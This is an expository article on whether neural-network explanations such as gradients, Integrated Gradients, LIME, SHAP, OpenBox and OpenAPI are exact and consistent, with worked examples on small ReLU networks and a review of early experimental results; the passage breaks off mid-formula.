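# Testing whether explanations of neural networks are exact and consistent, on synthetic and real data

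## What does it mean for an explanation to be exact or consistent?

A neural network classifier is a mathematical function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a score for each class. The features can be the brightness values of a photograph's pixels, or entries in a loan application such as income and existing debt. The numbers pass through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the values it receives, adds a constant, and applies a fixed function called the activation. A widely used activation is ReLU, $\max(0,z)$, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. At the output, the softmax function turns the raw scores $z_1,\dots,z_k$ into probabilities by assigning class $i$ the value $e^{z_i}/\sum_{j=1}^k e^{z_j}$.

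Anyone who has the weights can recompute every one of these steps, but a network may have millions of weights, and a person cannot tell from reading them why it rejected one loan application. Interpretation methods try to supply the reason, usually as an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its contribution to one output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines an attribution relative to a baseline, a second input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image. Errors can have legal consequences, because a US lender who turns down an applicant must state the principal reasons, and researchers have proposed explanation methods for writing those notices, as *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes.

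Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, explain a trained network with fixed weights by looking for a second model that a person can interpret. They require this model to be exact and consistent. It is exact if it is mathematically equivalent to the network, so that whatever it shows about a decision also holds for the network. It is consistent if it gives similar interpretations for similar inputs. Other authors use both words for other properties, and an explanation that passes a test of one property may fail a test of another.

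### The methods under test

The methods are easy to compare on a small network that takes two features and computes $f(x_1,x_2)=\min(x_1,x_2)$. A ReLU network can compute this as $x_1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$. The output is 1 at the input $(1,3)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0,0)$.

The gradient method, also known as saliency, scores each feature by the slope of the output with respect to that feature, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, which is how fast the output changes when the feature moves a little. Near $(1,3)$ the output equals $x_1$, so the scores are 1 and 0. Slopes mislead where a function has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the network's only feature.

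Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, much as an analyst would multiply coefficient by value in a linear model. Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, instead accumulates the slopes along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

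For the flattened network, this gives the full score of 1. In practice, programs approximate the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 points on the line.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the network's weights. It switches off random subsets of the features (for example, by greying out patches of an image), records the network's output each time, and fits a small linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to samples close to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores.

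Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP family of methods on them. One adds the features in some order, notes how much the output changes when feature $i$ arrives, and averages that change over all orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

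Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ features and $v(S)$, the value function, is the network's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The user has to choose how to represent absent features, either with a baseline value or by averaging over values from the dataset. In the example, whichever feature arrives first changes nothing and whichever arrives second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets one half. Lundberg and Lee also showed that LIME's regression returns exactly these values if it weights its samples in a particular way and includes every subset. Their KernelSHAP method samples subsets instead of including them all.

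The simplest method is removal, or ablation, which sets one feature to its baseline value and records how far the score drops. Researchers also use removal to check other methods, by deleting the features that an attribution ranks highest. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out that an image with pixels blanked out may be off-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, and that the score may drop for that reason alone.

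On the single input $(1,3)$ the methods already part ways.

| Method | Score for $x_1$ | Score for $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value, zero baseline | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| LIME, all four on-off combinations weighted equally | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Removal of one feature at a time | 1 | 1 | 2 |

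The LIME model also has an intercept of −1/4, so it predicts 3/4 for an input whose true output is 1. The arithmetic in every row is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues use the same function to compare Integrated Gradients with Shapley values, and they call preferring one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

### Three meanings of "exact"

Chu and colleagues call an explanation exact if it equals the function that the network applies around the input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the input space divides into regions, and within each region the scores before the softmax are a fixed linear function of the features. The weights of that function are the decision features, which Chu and colleagues compute from the network in closed form. In the example, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$ wherever $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$, so the decision features there are exactly $(1,0)$. Anyone can check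 this by computing the output with the network and with the weights. However, the explanation applies only within its own region. Once $x_1$ exceeds 3, the output depends on $x_2$ alone, which the weights $(1,0)$ don't show.

In work on Shapley values, a result is exact when it equals a defined target. In *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026), that target is the Shapley formula for a stated value function. The formula runs over all subsets of the features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. Computing the values exactly belongs to a class of problems that theorists regard as harder than NP-hard, so KernelSHAP and similar estimators only approximate them for neural networks. Boetius and colleagues instead compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on each value and narrow the gap until the two meet. This works for much larger sets of features than earlier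 exact methods could handle, though the running time can still grow exponentially.

An explanation can compute a quantity exactly even if that quantity is the wrong one to compute. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) considers the function $x_1x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$. With the baseline $(0,0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each feature 1/2. With the baseline $(1,0)$, it gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Both answers are exact, but they explain changes from different baselines. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) raises a stronger objection. It constructs functions and inputs where a feature irrelevant to the prediction has a non-zero exact Shapley value while a relevant feature has a value of zero, a problem that better computation cannot fix.

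The weakest property that sometimes passes for exactness is that the scores add up:

$$\sum_i a_i=f(x)-f(x')$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call this completeness, Lundberg and Lee call a closely related condition local accuracy, and game theorists call it efficiency. Wrong scores can easily satisfy it. For example, a network that computes $2x_1$ and ignores $x_2$ outputs 2 at the input $(1,1)$ and 0 at a zero baseline. The scores $(0,2)$ sum to the difference of 2, but they give all the credit to the feature the network ignores. The scores $(100,-98)$ also sum to 2. As Sarpong and Commey note, when input and baseline differ in several features, completeness guarantees only that at least one of them gets a non-zero score.

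The sum is still worth checking. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the check for Integrated Gradients because a mismatch shows that the program took too few steps along the line. But a correct sum is weak evidence that an attribution is right. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that if the class of possible models is rich enough, a user of any complete and linear method, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, may do no better than random guessing at tasks such as spotting a spurious feature.

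### What has to stay the same

Consistency always compares at least two explanations, and the word means little until one knows what differs between them.

Chu and colleagues compare explanations across different inputs to the same network. All inputs in one linear region share the same decision features, but the features can change abruptly at the border between regions. The two-feature minimum network returns 1 for both $(1,\,1.01)$ and $(1.01,\,1)$. Its decision features are $(1,0)$ for the first input and $(0,1)$ for the second, and both are exact. Shapley values with a zero baseline, by contrast, are one half for each feature at both inputs. Explanations that are exact in the local sense can therefore be inconsistent across inputs. Whether this is a fault depends on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) state in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, that on similar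 inputs a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. That assumption fails for the minimum function, because the outputs agree even though the computation behind them has changed.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, calls this property continuity. It uses "consistency" for whether repeated runs of the same method on the same input and network give the same explanation. LIME and KernelSHAP draw random samples, so two runs can return different scores. A plain gradient is the same on every run, but that is not evidence that it is a good explanation.

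Two networks can also compute the same function with different internal wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that their attributions should then be identical, a requirement they call implementation invariance, and they give a pair of networks that separates the methods:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-1-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big),\qquad g=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

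$f$ and $g$ give the same output for every input. At $(3,1)$, with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $(1.5,-0.5)$ for both. DeepLIFT, which passes differences from the baseline backwards through the layers, gives $(1.5,-0.5)$ for $f$ and $(2,-1)$ for $g$. Each pair sums to the correct output of 1, so checking for completeness would not reveal the discrepancy.

A retrained network usually computes a somewhat different function, so its explanation can change too. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, surveyed 77 public datasets and found that in 68% of them, SHAP rankings were unstable under retraining with another random seed. They also gave a computer-checked proof that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete all at once. "Complete" here means that the ranking puts every feature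 in order, with no ties. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models exist that rely on them in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model has to change between them. That change is correct, and averaging over many models removes it only by reporting the two features as tied.

One can also keep the input and the network fixed and change the method, as in the table above. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical order). Such disagreement does not show that any method is broken, since the methods may have different targets.

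"Consistency" has a different meaning in SHAP, where Lundberg and Lee use it for an axiom that compares two models, $f$ and $f'$, on the same input. If adding feature $i$ raises the output of $f'$ by at least as much as it raises the output of $f$, whichever other features are present, then the score of feature $i$ must be at least as high for $f'$ as for $f$. For example, if we add $x_1$ to the minimum function, the score of $x_1$ at $(1,3)$ must not fall; its Shapley value rises from 1/2 to 3/2. Game theorists call this property monotonicity, which is a better name because the axiom doesn't require explanations to agree across similar inputs, repeated runs or retrained networks. Among additive methods, only Shapley values satisfy the axiom together with local accuracy and a condition on missing features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) shows that Saabas values, an older way of scoring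 features in decision trees, violate the axiom even though they always add up to the right total.

### Faithful, plausible, or true to the data

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. They picked 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, and trained a simple classifier on features from Google's Inception network. On 60 other images, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

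Suppose an attribution for one of these predictions highlights the snow. The label of each photograph depends on the animal, so the animal is the data ground truth, and the attribution is wrong by that standard. But the classifier uses the snow, so the snow is the model ground truth, and the attribution is right by that standard. It is implausible, because most people would expect the animal's face to be highlighted. A heatmap over the muzzle would be plausible and match the data ground truth, but it would hide the classifier's reliance on the snow, which is the defect an auditor most needs to find. The data ground truth matches people's expectations here, but it doesn't always. If a designer sets each label by the colour of one corner pixel, that pixel is the data ground truth, however odd it looks.

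Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an interpretation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to humans. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Explanations can also help users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a text classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights reveal nothing about the classifier's reasoning. In the husky experiment's user study, 12 of 27 graduate students mentioned snow before seeing LIME's explanations, and 25 did afterwards. This is good evidence that the explanations were useful, but the evidence that they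 were faithful comes from the rigged training set and the classifier's behaviour on the other 60 images.

Background cues can also mislead classifiers that were not made bad on purpose. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) reports that the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models that link pictures with text, remain vulnerable to correlations between objects and their backgrounds. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) gives an example of CLIP predicting "water ouzel", a bird, from the surrounding water. In the same study, background-driven errors were only a small fraction of the total, and most errors came from confusing similar classes. A mistake on an unusual background is therefore weak evidence about which features the model used.

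The reference answer used in a test determines what the test can show. According to the online catalogue of evaluation metrics from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, a reference answer from the process that generated the data can test faithfulness, while one from human annotators tests plausibility. Testing faithfulness this way assumes that an accurate model has learned the intended rule. That assumption can fail when snow and wolves always appear together, because a model can then identify wolves accurately by detecting snow.

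Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that anyone would find a strictly faithful interpretation. Because an interpretation simplifies the model, they argued, it must differ from the model on some inputs, so they proposed degrees of faithfulness instead. Their argument is sound for explanations that simplify, but it does not apply to the linear function of a single region, which leaves out nothing about the scores in that region. In this sense, exactness is the limiting case of faithfulness. Degrees of faithfulness below that limit are open to dispute. Shanklin and colleagues describe faithfulness as an incompletely specified requirement and prove that accepted criteria for it can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of those criteria are comprehensiveness, which tests whether deleting the selected features lowers the score a lot, and sufficiency, which tests whether keeping only those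 features avoids lowering it. At $(1,3)$, an explanation of the minimum network that selects only $x_1$ gets the best possible result for comprehensiveness, because deleting $x_1$ takes the output from 1 to 0. The same explanation fails completely on sufficiency, because keeping only $x_1$ also takes the output from 1 to 0.

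## When can an exact explanation be computed?

An exact explanation for one input to a piecewise linear network can be computed by matrix multiplication alone. The input determines which ReLU units pass their value on and which return zero. With those fixed, every step before the softmax is linear, possibly with a constant term, so the steps can be combined into a single step of the same form. Chu and colleagues based their OpenBox procedure on this observation.

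### One matrix and one bias

In a network with $L$ layers of weights, layer $l$ computes $z_l=W_l a_{l-1}+b_l$. Here $a_0=x$ is the input, $a_l=\mathrm{ReLU}(z_l)$ is the output of hidden layer $l$, and $z_L$ holds the class scores. For a given input, each hidden unit is on if its entry in $z_l$ is positive and off otherwise. The full list of these states is the configuration.

Let $D_l$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit of layer $l$ that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. For this input $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_l)$ equals $D_l z_l$, with no approximation, so

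$$z_{l+1}=W_{l+1}D_l\,z_l+b_{l+1}.$$

Since $z_1$ is a linear function of $x$, so is $z_2$, and then $z_3$, up to the scores. The combined weights and bias start at $\hat W_1=W_1$ and $\hat b_1=b_1$ and grow by one layer at a time:

$$\hat W_{l+1}=W_{l+1}D_l\hat W_l,\qquad \hat b_{l+1}=W_{l+1}D_l\hat b_l+b_{l+1}.$$

The network's output for this input is then $\mathrm{softmax}(\hat W_L x+\hat b_L)$, and row $c$ of $\hat W_L$ holds the decision features of class $c$. For other piecewise linear activations, the slope of the active piece replaces the 0 or 1 in $D_l$, and its intercept goes into the bias.

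A network with two hidden units is small enough to do by hand:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1),\qquad z=2h_1-h_2.$$

At $(1,\,0.5)$ both units have input 0.5 and are on. Substitution gives $z=2(x_1-x_2)-(x_1+x_2-1)=x_1-3x_2+1$, so the weights are $(1,-3)$ and the bias is 1. The score is $1-1.5+1=0.5$, which matches the network's output. At $(0.6,\,0.3)$ the second unit has input −0.1 and is off, leaving $z=2(x_1-x_2)$, with weights $(2,-2)$, bias 0 and a score of 0.6. Since each of the two units can be on or off, the network has four configurations.

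| $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Inputs | Weights | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | $x_1>x_2$ and $x_1+x_2>1$ | (1, −3) | 1 |
| on | off | $x_1>x_2$ and $x_1+x_2\le 1$ | (2, −2) | 0 |
| off | on | $x_1\le x_2$ and $x_1+x_2>1$ | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| off | off | $x_1\le x_2$ and $x_1+x_2\le 1$ | (0, 0) | 0 |

### Which inputs share the weights

Chu and colleagues prove that the inputs with a given configuration form a convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents. A first-layer unit is on when its entry of $W_1x+b_1$ is positive, which is a linear inequality in $x$, and off when the opposite inequality holds. For all inputs with the same first-layer states, $z_2$ equals $\hat W_2x+\hat b_2$, so linear inequalities in $x$ also determine the second layer's states, and so on up to the last hidden layer. Each inequality holds on one side of a flat boundary. That side is convex, and the overlap of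 convex sets is convex. Chu and colleagues count $2N$ inequalities for $N$ hidden units, because with a general piecewise linear activation each unit's input lies in an interval with two ends. With ReLU, one inequality per unit is enough.

These inequalities are part of the explanation. At $(1,\,0.5)$ the weights $(1,-3)$ apply because $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$ and the two sum to more than 1, and they stop applying when either condition fails. Chu and colleagues call the coefficients in these conditions polytope boundary features. In a larger network, many of the inequalities are redundant because the others imply them, and OpenBox drops these.

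*The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) uses "polytope" only for bounded sets. By that definition, the four regions in the table are not polytopes because each is an infinite wedge, but they become polytopes if the features have a limited range, as pixel values do. The paper also identifies six different definitions of "linear region" in the literature. One small network in the paper has three, four, five or seven regions, depending on the definition. OpenBox uses the finest division, which separates inputs by configuration, so two inputs from different regions may still have the same weights.

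### One input is cheap, the whole network is not

OpenBox takes the training inputs one at a time and computes each one's configuration with a forward pass. If the configuration is new, it also computes and stores the combined weights, the bias and the inequalities. With layer sizes $n_1,\dots,n_{L+1}$, from input to output, each new region requires $\sum_{l=2}^{L} n_{l+1}n_l(n_1+1)$ multiplications. For 784 inputs, hidden layers of 256, 128 and 100 units, and 10 classes, that is about 37 million, compared with roughly 250,000 for a forward pass. Most of the 37 million are used to compute the region's boundaries. If only the weights for one class are needed, backpropagation can find them and takes about as much computation as a prediction.

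For a fixed network, the total computation OpenBox needs grows in proportion to the number of training inputs. It finds only the regions that those inputs occupy, and adds another when a new input falls outside them. Each explanation it returns is exact, but the collection is usually incomplete, because matching the whole network would require every region.

Gaines and Bi (2026) show in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* how far it is feasible to list every region. Their algorithm starts in one region and tests, for each hidden unit, whether flipping that unit's state leads into a neighbouring region. Each test is a linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. The algorithm then repeats these tests from each neighbour. Networks with 5 inputs and four hidden layers of 16 units had about 5 million regions on average. That is a tiny share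 of the $2^{64}$ conceivable configurations, because the states of later units depend on those of earlier ones. For a network with 8 inputs and 128 hidden units, trained on California house prices, a full list was not feasible, and Gaines and Bi stopped the search at 8 million regions. Listing every region is much harder for image classifiers. In trained networks, the number of regions typically grows as a power of the number of ReLU units, with the input dimension as the exponent (*Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks*, 2020), and images often have a thousand dimensions or more.

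Better algorithms will extend these limits but probably not remove them. Stargalla and colleagues prove that counting the regions is #P-hard even with a single hidden layer, which puts it in the same class of difficulty as computing exact Shapley values. Deciding whether two networks compute the same function is also intractable in general when they have two or more hidden layers. Implementation invariance, the requirement that such networks get identical attributions, is therefore easy to test on pairs built to be equivalent but hard to test on pairs found in practice.

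### Gradients before and after the softmax

Differentiating $\hat W_Lx+\hat b_L$ with respect to $x$ gives $\hat W_L$. The decision features of a class are therefore the gradient of its score before the softmax, and inside a region OpenBox returns the same numbers as the plain gradient method. OpenBox also gives the bias and the boundaries of the region where these numbers hold.

The gradient of a class probability is a different quantity. Write $w_j$ for the decision features of class $j$ and $p_j$ for its probability. A formula that Lerma and Lucas (2023) derive in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* can be rearranged as

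$$\nabla p_c=p_c\sum_{j\neq c}p_j\,(w_c-w_j).$$

Each other class contributes the difference between the weights of class $c$ and its own, in proportion to its probability. With two classes there is only one difference, so $\nabla p_1=p_1p_2\,(w_1-w_2)$. The gradient always points in the direction of $w_1-w_2$, but its length varies with $p_1p_2$. Suppose the example network is a two-class classifier in which the other class always scores 0. At $(1,\,0.5)$ the probability is 0.62 and its gradient is about $(0.235,-0.705)$. The input $(5,0)$ lies in the same region and has the same weights, $(1,-3)$. There the score is 6, the probability is 0.998, and the gradient is only about $(0.0025,-0.0074)$.

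With three or more classes, the direction of the probability gradient can also change within one region, because the mix of probabilities changes. *Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) claims that gradient-based weights differ between inputs in the same region. This is true of probability gradients and of methods that multiply by the input, but it is false of the gradient of the score, which is the same throughout a region.

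Papers disagree on whether the gradient of a class's score or of its probability makes the better explanation. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) gives an example with Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap from gradients in a late layer of an image classifier. In a picture of a cat and a dog, with "tiger cat" as the class to explain, the version based on scores also highlights the dog. The version based on probabilities avoids this by subtracting the heatmaps of rival classes. Lerma and Lucas also prefer probabilities in general, but they make an exception for Grad-CAM because the probability gradients can vanish when the network is confident.

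*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to every class score can change the scores' gradients arbitrarily without changing any of the predicted probabilities. In the two-class example, adding $3x_2$ to both scores changes the weights at $(1,\,0.5)$ from $(1,-3)$ and $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$ and $(0,3)$. The weights for the first class no longer involve $x_2$, although the classifier behaves exactly as before. Both sets of weights describe their scores exactly, but only the difference between the two classes' weights, $(1,-3)$ in both cases, is determined by the predicted probabilities.

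### Recovering the weights from outputs alone

An outsider can also measure that difference. Many companies offer a classifier through an API, an interface that returns predictions but hides the weights. Cong and colleagues devised OpenAPI, a method that recovers the decision features of a piecewise linear model from the class probabilities it returns.

Dividing one softmax probability by another cancels the common denominator, and taking the logarithm removes the exponentials. Within one region,

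$$\ln\frac{p_c}{p_{c'}}=D_{c,c'}\cdot x+B_{c,c'},$$

where $D_{c,c'}=w_c-w_{c'}$ and $B_{c,c'}$ is the difference between the two biases. With $d$ features there are $d+1$ unknowns, and each query to the API supplies one equation. The input itself and $d$ random points near it are therefore enough to solve for the unknowns, provided that all of them lie in one region.

Those $d+1$ equations don't show whether the points all lie in the same region. In the two-class example, suppose the points are $(1,\,0.5)$, $(1.2,\,0.5)$ and $(0.6,\,0.3)$, with log-ratios of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.6. Solving the equations gives weights $(1,-2.5)$ and bias 0.75, which is wrong for every region of the network, because the third point lies across a border. OpenAPI therefore adds one more point. At $(1,\,0.7)$ this solution predicts a log-ratio of 0, but the network gives −0.1. The $d+2$ equations are inconsistent,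 so the method halves the width of its sampling box and draws new points. If the first box reached 0.5 to each side of $(1,\,0.5)$, the next one reaches 0.25 and touches the borders only at two corners. All four equations are now consistent, and their solution is $(1,-3)$ with bias 1.

Cong and colleagues prove that a solution to all $d+2$ equations is correct with probability 1. Any $d+1$ of the points determine a unique solution, since random points in $d$ dimensions almost never all fall on one flat surface of dimension $d-1$. Suppose one point belongs to a region with different parameters. The other $d+1$ points already fix the solution, so that point can satisfy it only where the two linear functions are equal, which is at most another such flat surface. There are finitely many regions and so finitely many of these surfaces, and a random point has zero probability of landing on any of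 them. The halving also ends with probability 1, because an input that is not exactly on a border has some box around it that fits inside its region.

For each class $c$, OpenAPI reports the unweighted average of $D_{c,c'}$ over all other classes $c'$. An implausible class therefore counts as much as a close competitor, whereas the gradient of the probability gives almost all the weight to the close competitor. The average is constant throughout a region, as Cong and colleagues wanted, but the single difference $D_{c,c'}$ better answers a question such as "why a coat and not a pullover?" OpenAPI also needs the probabilities of all classes, so it does not work on a service that returns only a label. For an image of 784 pixels, it makes 785 new queries per round.

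The guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, and it weakens when the softmax saturates, meaning that one probability is almost 1. To four decimal places, the example classifier returns 0.9975 at both $(5,0)$ and $(5.001,\,0)$. Someone working from these outputs would conclude that $x_1$ has no effect, though its weight is 1. With full machine precision the problem still occurs, but only at probabilities closer to 1. Cong and colleagues report that very small boxes made every method they tested less accurate, both because the outputs hardly differed and because equations from nearly identical points amplify rounding errors. OpenAPI partly avoids this by starting with a large box and stopping at the first one that works, but that doesn't help with a confident prediction close to a border, where only a tiny box fits.

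### Smooth activations

Chu and colleagues left smooth activations such as sigmoid and tanh to future work. These functions have no straight pieces, so there is generally no region around an input, however small, where one set of linear weights gives the network's output exactly. The gradient at the input only approximates how the output changes away from it.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) partly achieves this for models in the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families. It holds some nonlinear factors constant at the values they take for one text and differentiates only the rest. Multiplying the resulting matrices by the input reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about $10^{-6}$, which the ordinary gradient does not do. For example, take the activation $x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. At $x=1$ the frozen factor is $\sigma(1)\approx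 0.73$, which gives the exact output when multiplied by $x$ but differs from the true slope of 0.93. A region's weights have to be right for every input in the region. Reproducing a single output is a weaker test, since many different matrices turn a given input vector into the same output vector.

### What exact weights leave open

Exact weights do not necessarily predict what happens when a feature is absent. At $(1,\,0.5)$ the weight of $x_1$ is 1, so the local function predicts that setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the score from 0.5 to −0.5. The network returns 0, because the change switches off both units and moves the input into another region. Exact weights can therefore do badly on infidelity, a metric that compares the changes an attribution predicts with the actual changes in the network's output. The features' contributions, computed as weight times value, also do not add up to the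 score. They are 1 for $x_1$ and −1.5 for $x_2$, which sum to −0.5, and the score of 0.5 includes a bias of 1 that belongs to neither feature.

Shapley values measure how much a feature changes the score compared with its absence. With a zero baseline, $x_1$ adds 2 to the score when it is added first and 0.5 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 1.25. The value of $x_2$ is −0.75, and the two sum to 0.5. Linear regions help compute these values for larger networks. The algorithm of Boetius and colleagues starts with all subsets of the other features in one group and bounds a feature's contribution over that group. For $x_1$, the tightest possible bounds are 0.5 and 2. The algorithm then splits the group into subsets with and without another feature, here $x_2$, and bounds the contribution over each half. A group needs no more splitting once its lower and upper bounds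 are equal, which can happen early if the contribution is linear or constant over the group.

How much this saves depends on the data. On tabular datasets, a program that enumerates every subset ran out of memory beyond $2^{20}$ subsets, while the new algorithm computed exact values for $2^{25}$ in about five minutes. It took 34 seconds on an image of a handwritten digit divided into 64 patches, which have $2^{64}$ subsets. Boetius and colleagues found that the output was constant across many of these subsets, which made the image easier than their number suggests. This is probably because most of the image is black and the baseline is black too. On a sonar dataset with 60 features, the algorithm narrowed the values to within 10% of the network's output but got no further before a ten-minute limit, and on three datasets with fewer than 60 features it found no tight bounds. The algorithm can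 in principle compute exact values for networks with smooth activations, since a Shapley value depends only on the outputs for a finite number of inputs, but these networks take longer. On a mushroom dataset, the exact values took 25 seconds for a ReLU network, 70 for one with the activation Swish and 670 for one with tanh.

Exact weights also do not rank features as a person would. A weight is a rate per unit, so recording income in thousands of dollars instead of dollars multiplies its weight by a thousand without changing any decision. In the last row of the table, both weights are zero. This exactly describes the network's behaviour near $(0.2,\,0.4)$, but raising $x_1$ above 0.4 would change the score. Exact weights can still be unreadable. Chu and colleagues found them cluttered for a network that distinguished coats from pullovers, and got clearer ones only by training a different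 network with constraints that kept its weights sparse and non-negative.

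## What did the first tests of exactness and consistency show?

Chu and colleagues tested OpenBox in 2018 on networks with at most 22 hidden units and compared it only with LIME. A year later, Cong and colleagues tested OpenAPI on larger models, compared it with more methods, and scored the explanations against reference weights. In both papers, the exact method did better in nearly every comparison. Some of those results were certain before anyone ran the experiments, and others depend on design choices.

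### The OpenBox networks

The first dataset was synthetic, with 20,000 points that Chu and colleagues drew uniformly from a four-sided area of the plane, 6,961 of them positive and 13,039 negative. They trained a network on all the points, so there was no test set, and it classified 99.9% correctly. Its 22 hidden units allow $2^{22}$ conceivable on-off configurations, about 4.2 million, but only 266 occurred among the points. This is partly because each of the four units in the first hidden layer divides the plane with one straight line. Four lines cut a plane into at most 11 pieces, so at least five of that layer's 16 on-off patterns can never occur.

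Chu and colleagues coloured each point by its configuration, and the colours formed convex polygons, as their theorem requires. In each polygon that contained both classes, the local classifier supplied a straight piece of the boundary between them, and these pieces joined to form the network's boundary. The plot illustrates the theorem, but Chu and colleagues did not score any explanations on this dataset.

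For real data, they used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. One task was to separate ankle boots from bags and the other was to separate coats from pullovers, each with 8,000 training and 6,000 test images. They also trained a second version of every network with the constraints that keep weights sparse and non-negative.

| Data | Units per layer | Conceivable configurations | Used by the plain network | Used by the constrained network |
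|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic points | 2, 4, 16, 2, 2 | $2^{22}$ | 266 | 41 |
| Boots and bags | 784, 8, 2, 2 | $2^{10}$ | 78 | 3 |
| Coats and pullovers | 784, 8, 2, 2 | $2^{10}$ | 23 | 18 |

These networks are easy to explain because they are fairly close to a single linear classifier. On boots and bags, logistic regression, which uses one set of weights for all images, reached 99.7% test accuracy, against 99.9% for the plain network. The gap was wider on coats and pullovers, at 83.9% against 86.8%. The constrained networks were even closer to a single linear classifier, since one region held 7,988 of the 8,000 training images of boots and bags and 7,874 of the 8,000 of coats and pullovers.

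### Agreement with the network's predictions

To test exactness, Chu and colleagues sampled 600 test images for each pair of classes, because LIME could not process the full set within 24 hours. For each image, they compared the network's probability with the probability from OpenBox's local classifier and the prediction from LIME's linear model. OpenBox matched the network on every image. LIME's predictions were somewhat off for boots and bags and far off for coats and pullovers, and some fell outside the range from 0 to 1.

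OpenBox was bound to pass this test unless it had a programming error, because it multiplies out the network's own weights. A stored list of the network's outputs would also pass, without explaining anything.

The LIME result is more informative, because nothing forces LIME's model to agree with the network. It is fair to criticise a local model for mispredicting the image it is supposed to explain. However, LIME fits its model to many altered copies of the image, to approximate the network's average behaviour over a neighbourhood that may span many linear regions. The best fit need not match the network on the original image, so the error there does not show how good the approximation is over the neighbourhood.

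Dhurandhar, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, in *Locally Invariant Explanations*, use the same comparison under the name infidelity, which is the average absolute gap between the two predictions. They also use a variant, generalized infidelity, that an exact method can fail. It takes the local model $g_{x'}$ fitted at a neighbour $x'$ and uses it to predict the network's output at $x$:

$$\mathrm{GI}=\operatorname*{average}_{x}\ \operatorname*{average}_{x'\in N(x)}\ \big|f(x)-g_{x'}(x)\big|,$$

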